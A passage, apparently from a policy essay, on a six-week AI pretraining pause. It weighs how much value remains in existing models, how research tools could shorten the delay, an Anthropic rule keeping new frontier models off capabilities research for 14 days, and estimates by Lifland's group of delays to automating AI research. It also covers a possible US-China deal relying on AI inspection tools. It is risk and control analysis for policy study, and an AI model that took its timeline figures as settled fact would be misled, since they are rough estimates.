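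There is probably a lot left to gain from those models. In the diagnostic trial, physicians with a language model did barely better than physicians without one, although the model alone did far better. Programmers with agents wrote much more code but released only slightly more software. Better ways of working with existing models might recover some of what people are losing. A slower pace would also make this work more worthwhile, because new models often make software written for old ones obsolete. Suppose a team needs four months to build an assistant, and the next model will make it useless six months after the team starts. People would get two months of use from it, or three and a half if the next model arrived six weeks later.

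In November METR's staff judged none of the new tests that existing models designed useful, so a pause would probably leave people with good coaches and fairly good research collaborators, but not a strategic adviser they could safely rely on. Light further training might improve the models' judgement, but it could help AI developers too. A pause also would not protect against misuse of models that are already on sale or free to download.

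Better tools could also undo part of the slowdown. By the rough figures above, a tool that made AI research 5% faster for a year would bring dangerous AI forward by more than two weeks, while the six-week delay in pretraining puts it off by a few days. People who want to use the pause well would therefore do better to build assistants for epidemic planners and treaty negotiators than for engineers at AI companies.

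Anthropic's other new rule draws a similar line inside the company. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research that makes future models more capable, but it may use it for alignment, security and safety work. This is differential development on a very small scale. However, the company decides which category a piece of research falls into, and a researcher who asks an assistant why a model generalises badly could be working on either capabilities or safety. Lifland's group estimates that if the 14-day rule applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to set a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects to delay the first milestone by about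 two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

How long a slowdown could last depends on rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than the American lead allows, and therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal with China.

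Such a deal would need the negotiation and inspection tools that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe. These tools could run on existing models and would do little to speed up AI research, so they would score well in the formula with almost anyone's inputs. It is harder to say whether two governments that distrust each other would trust an AI inspector that one of them had built.
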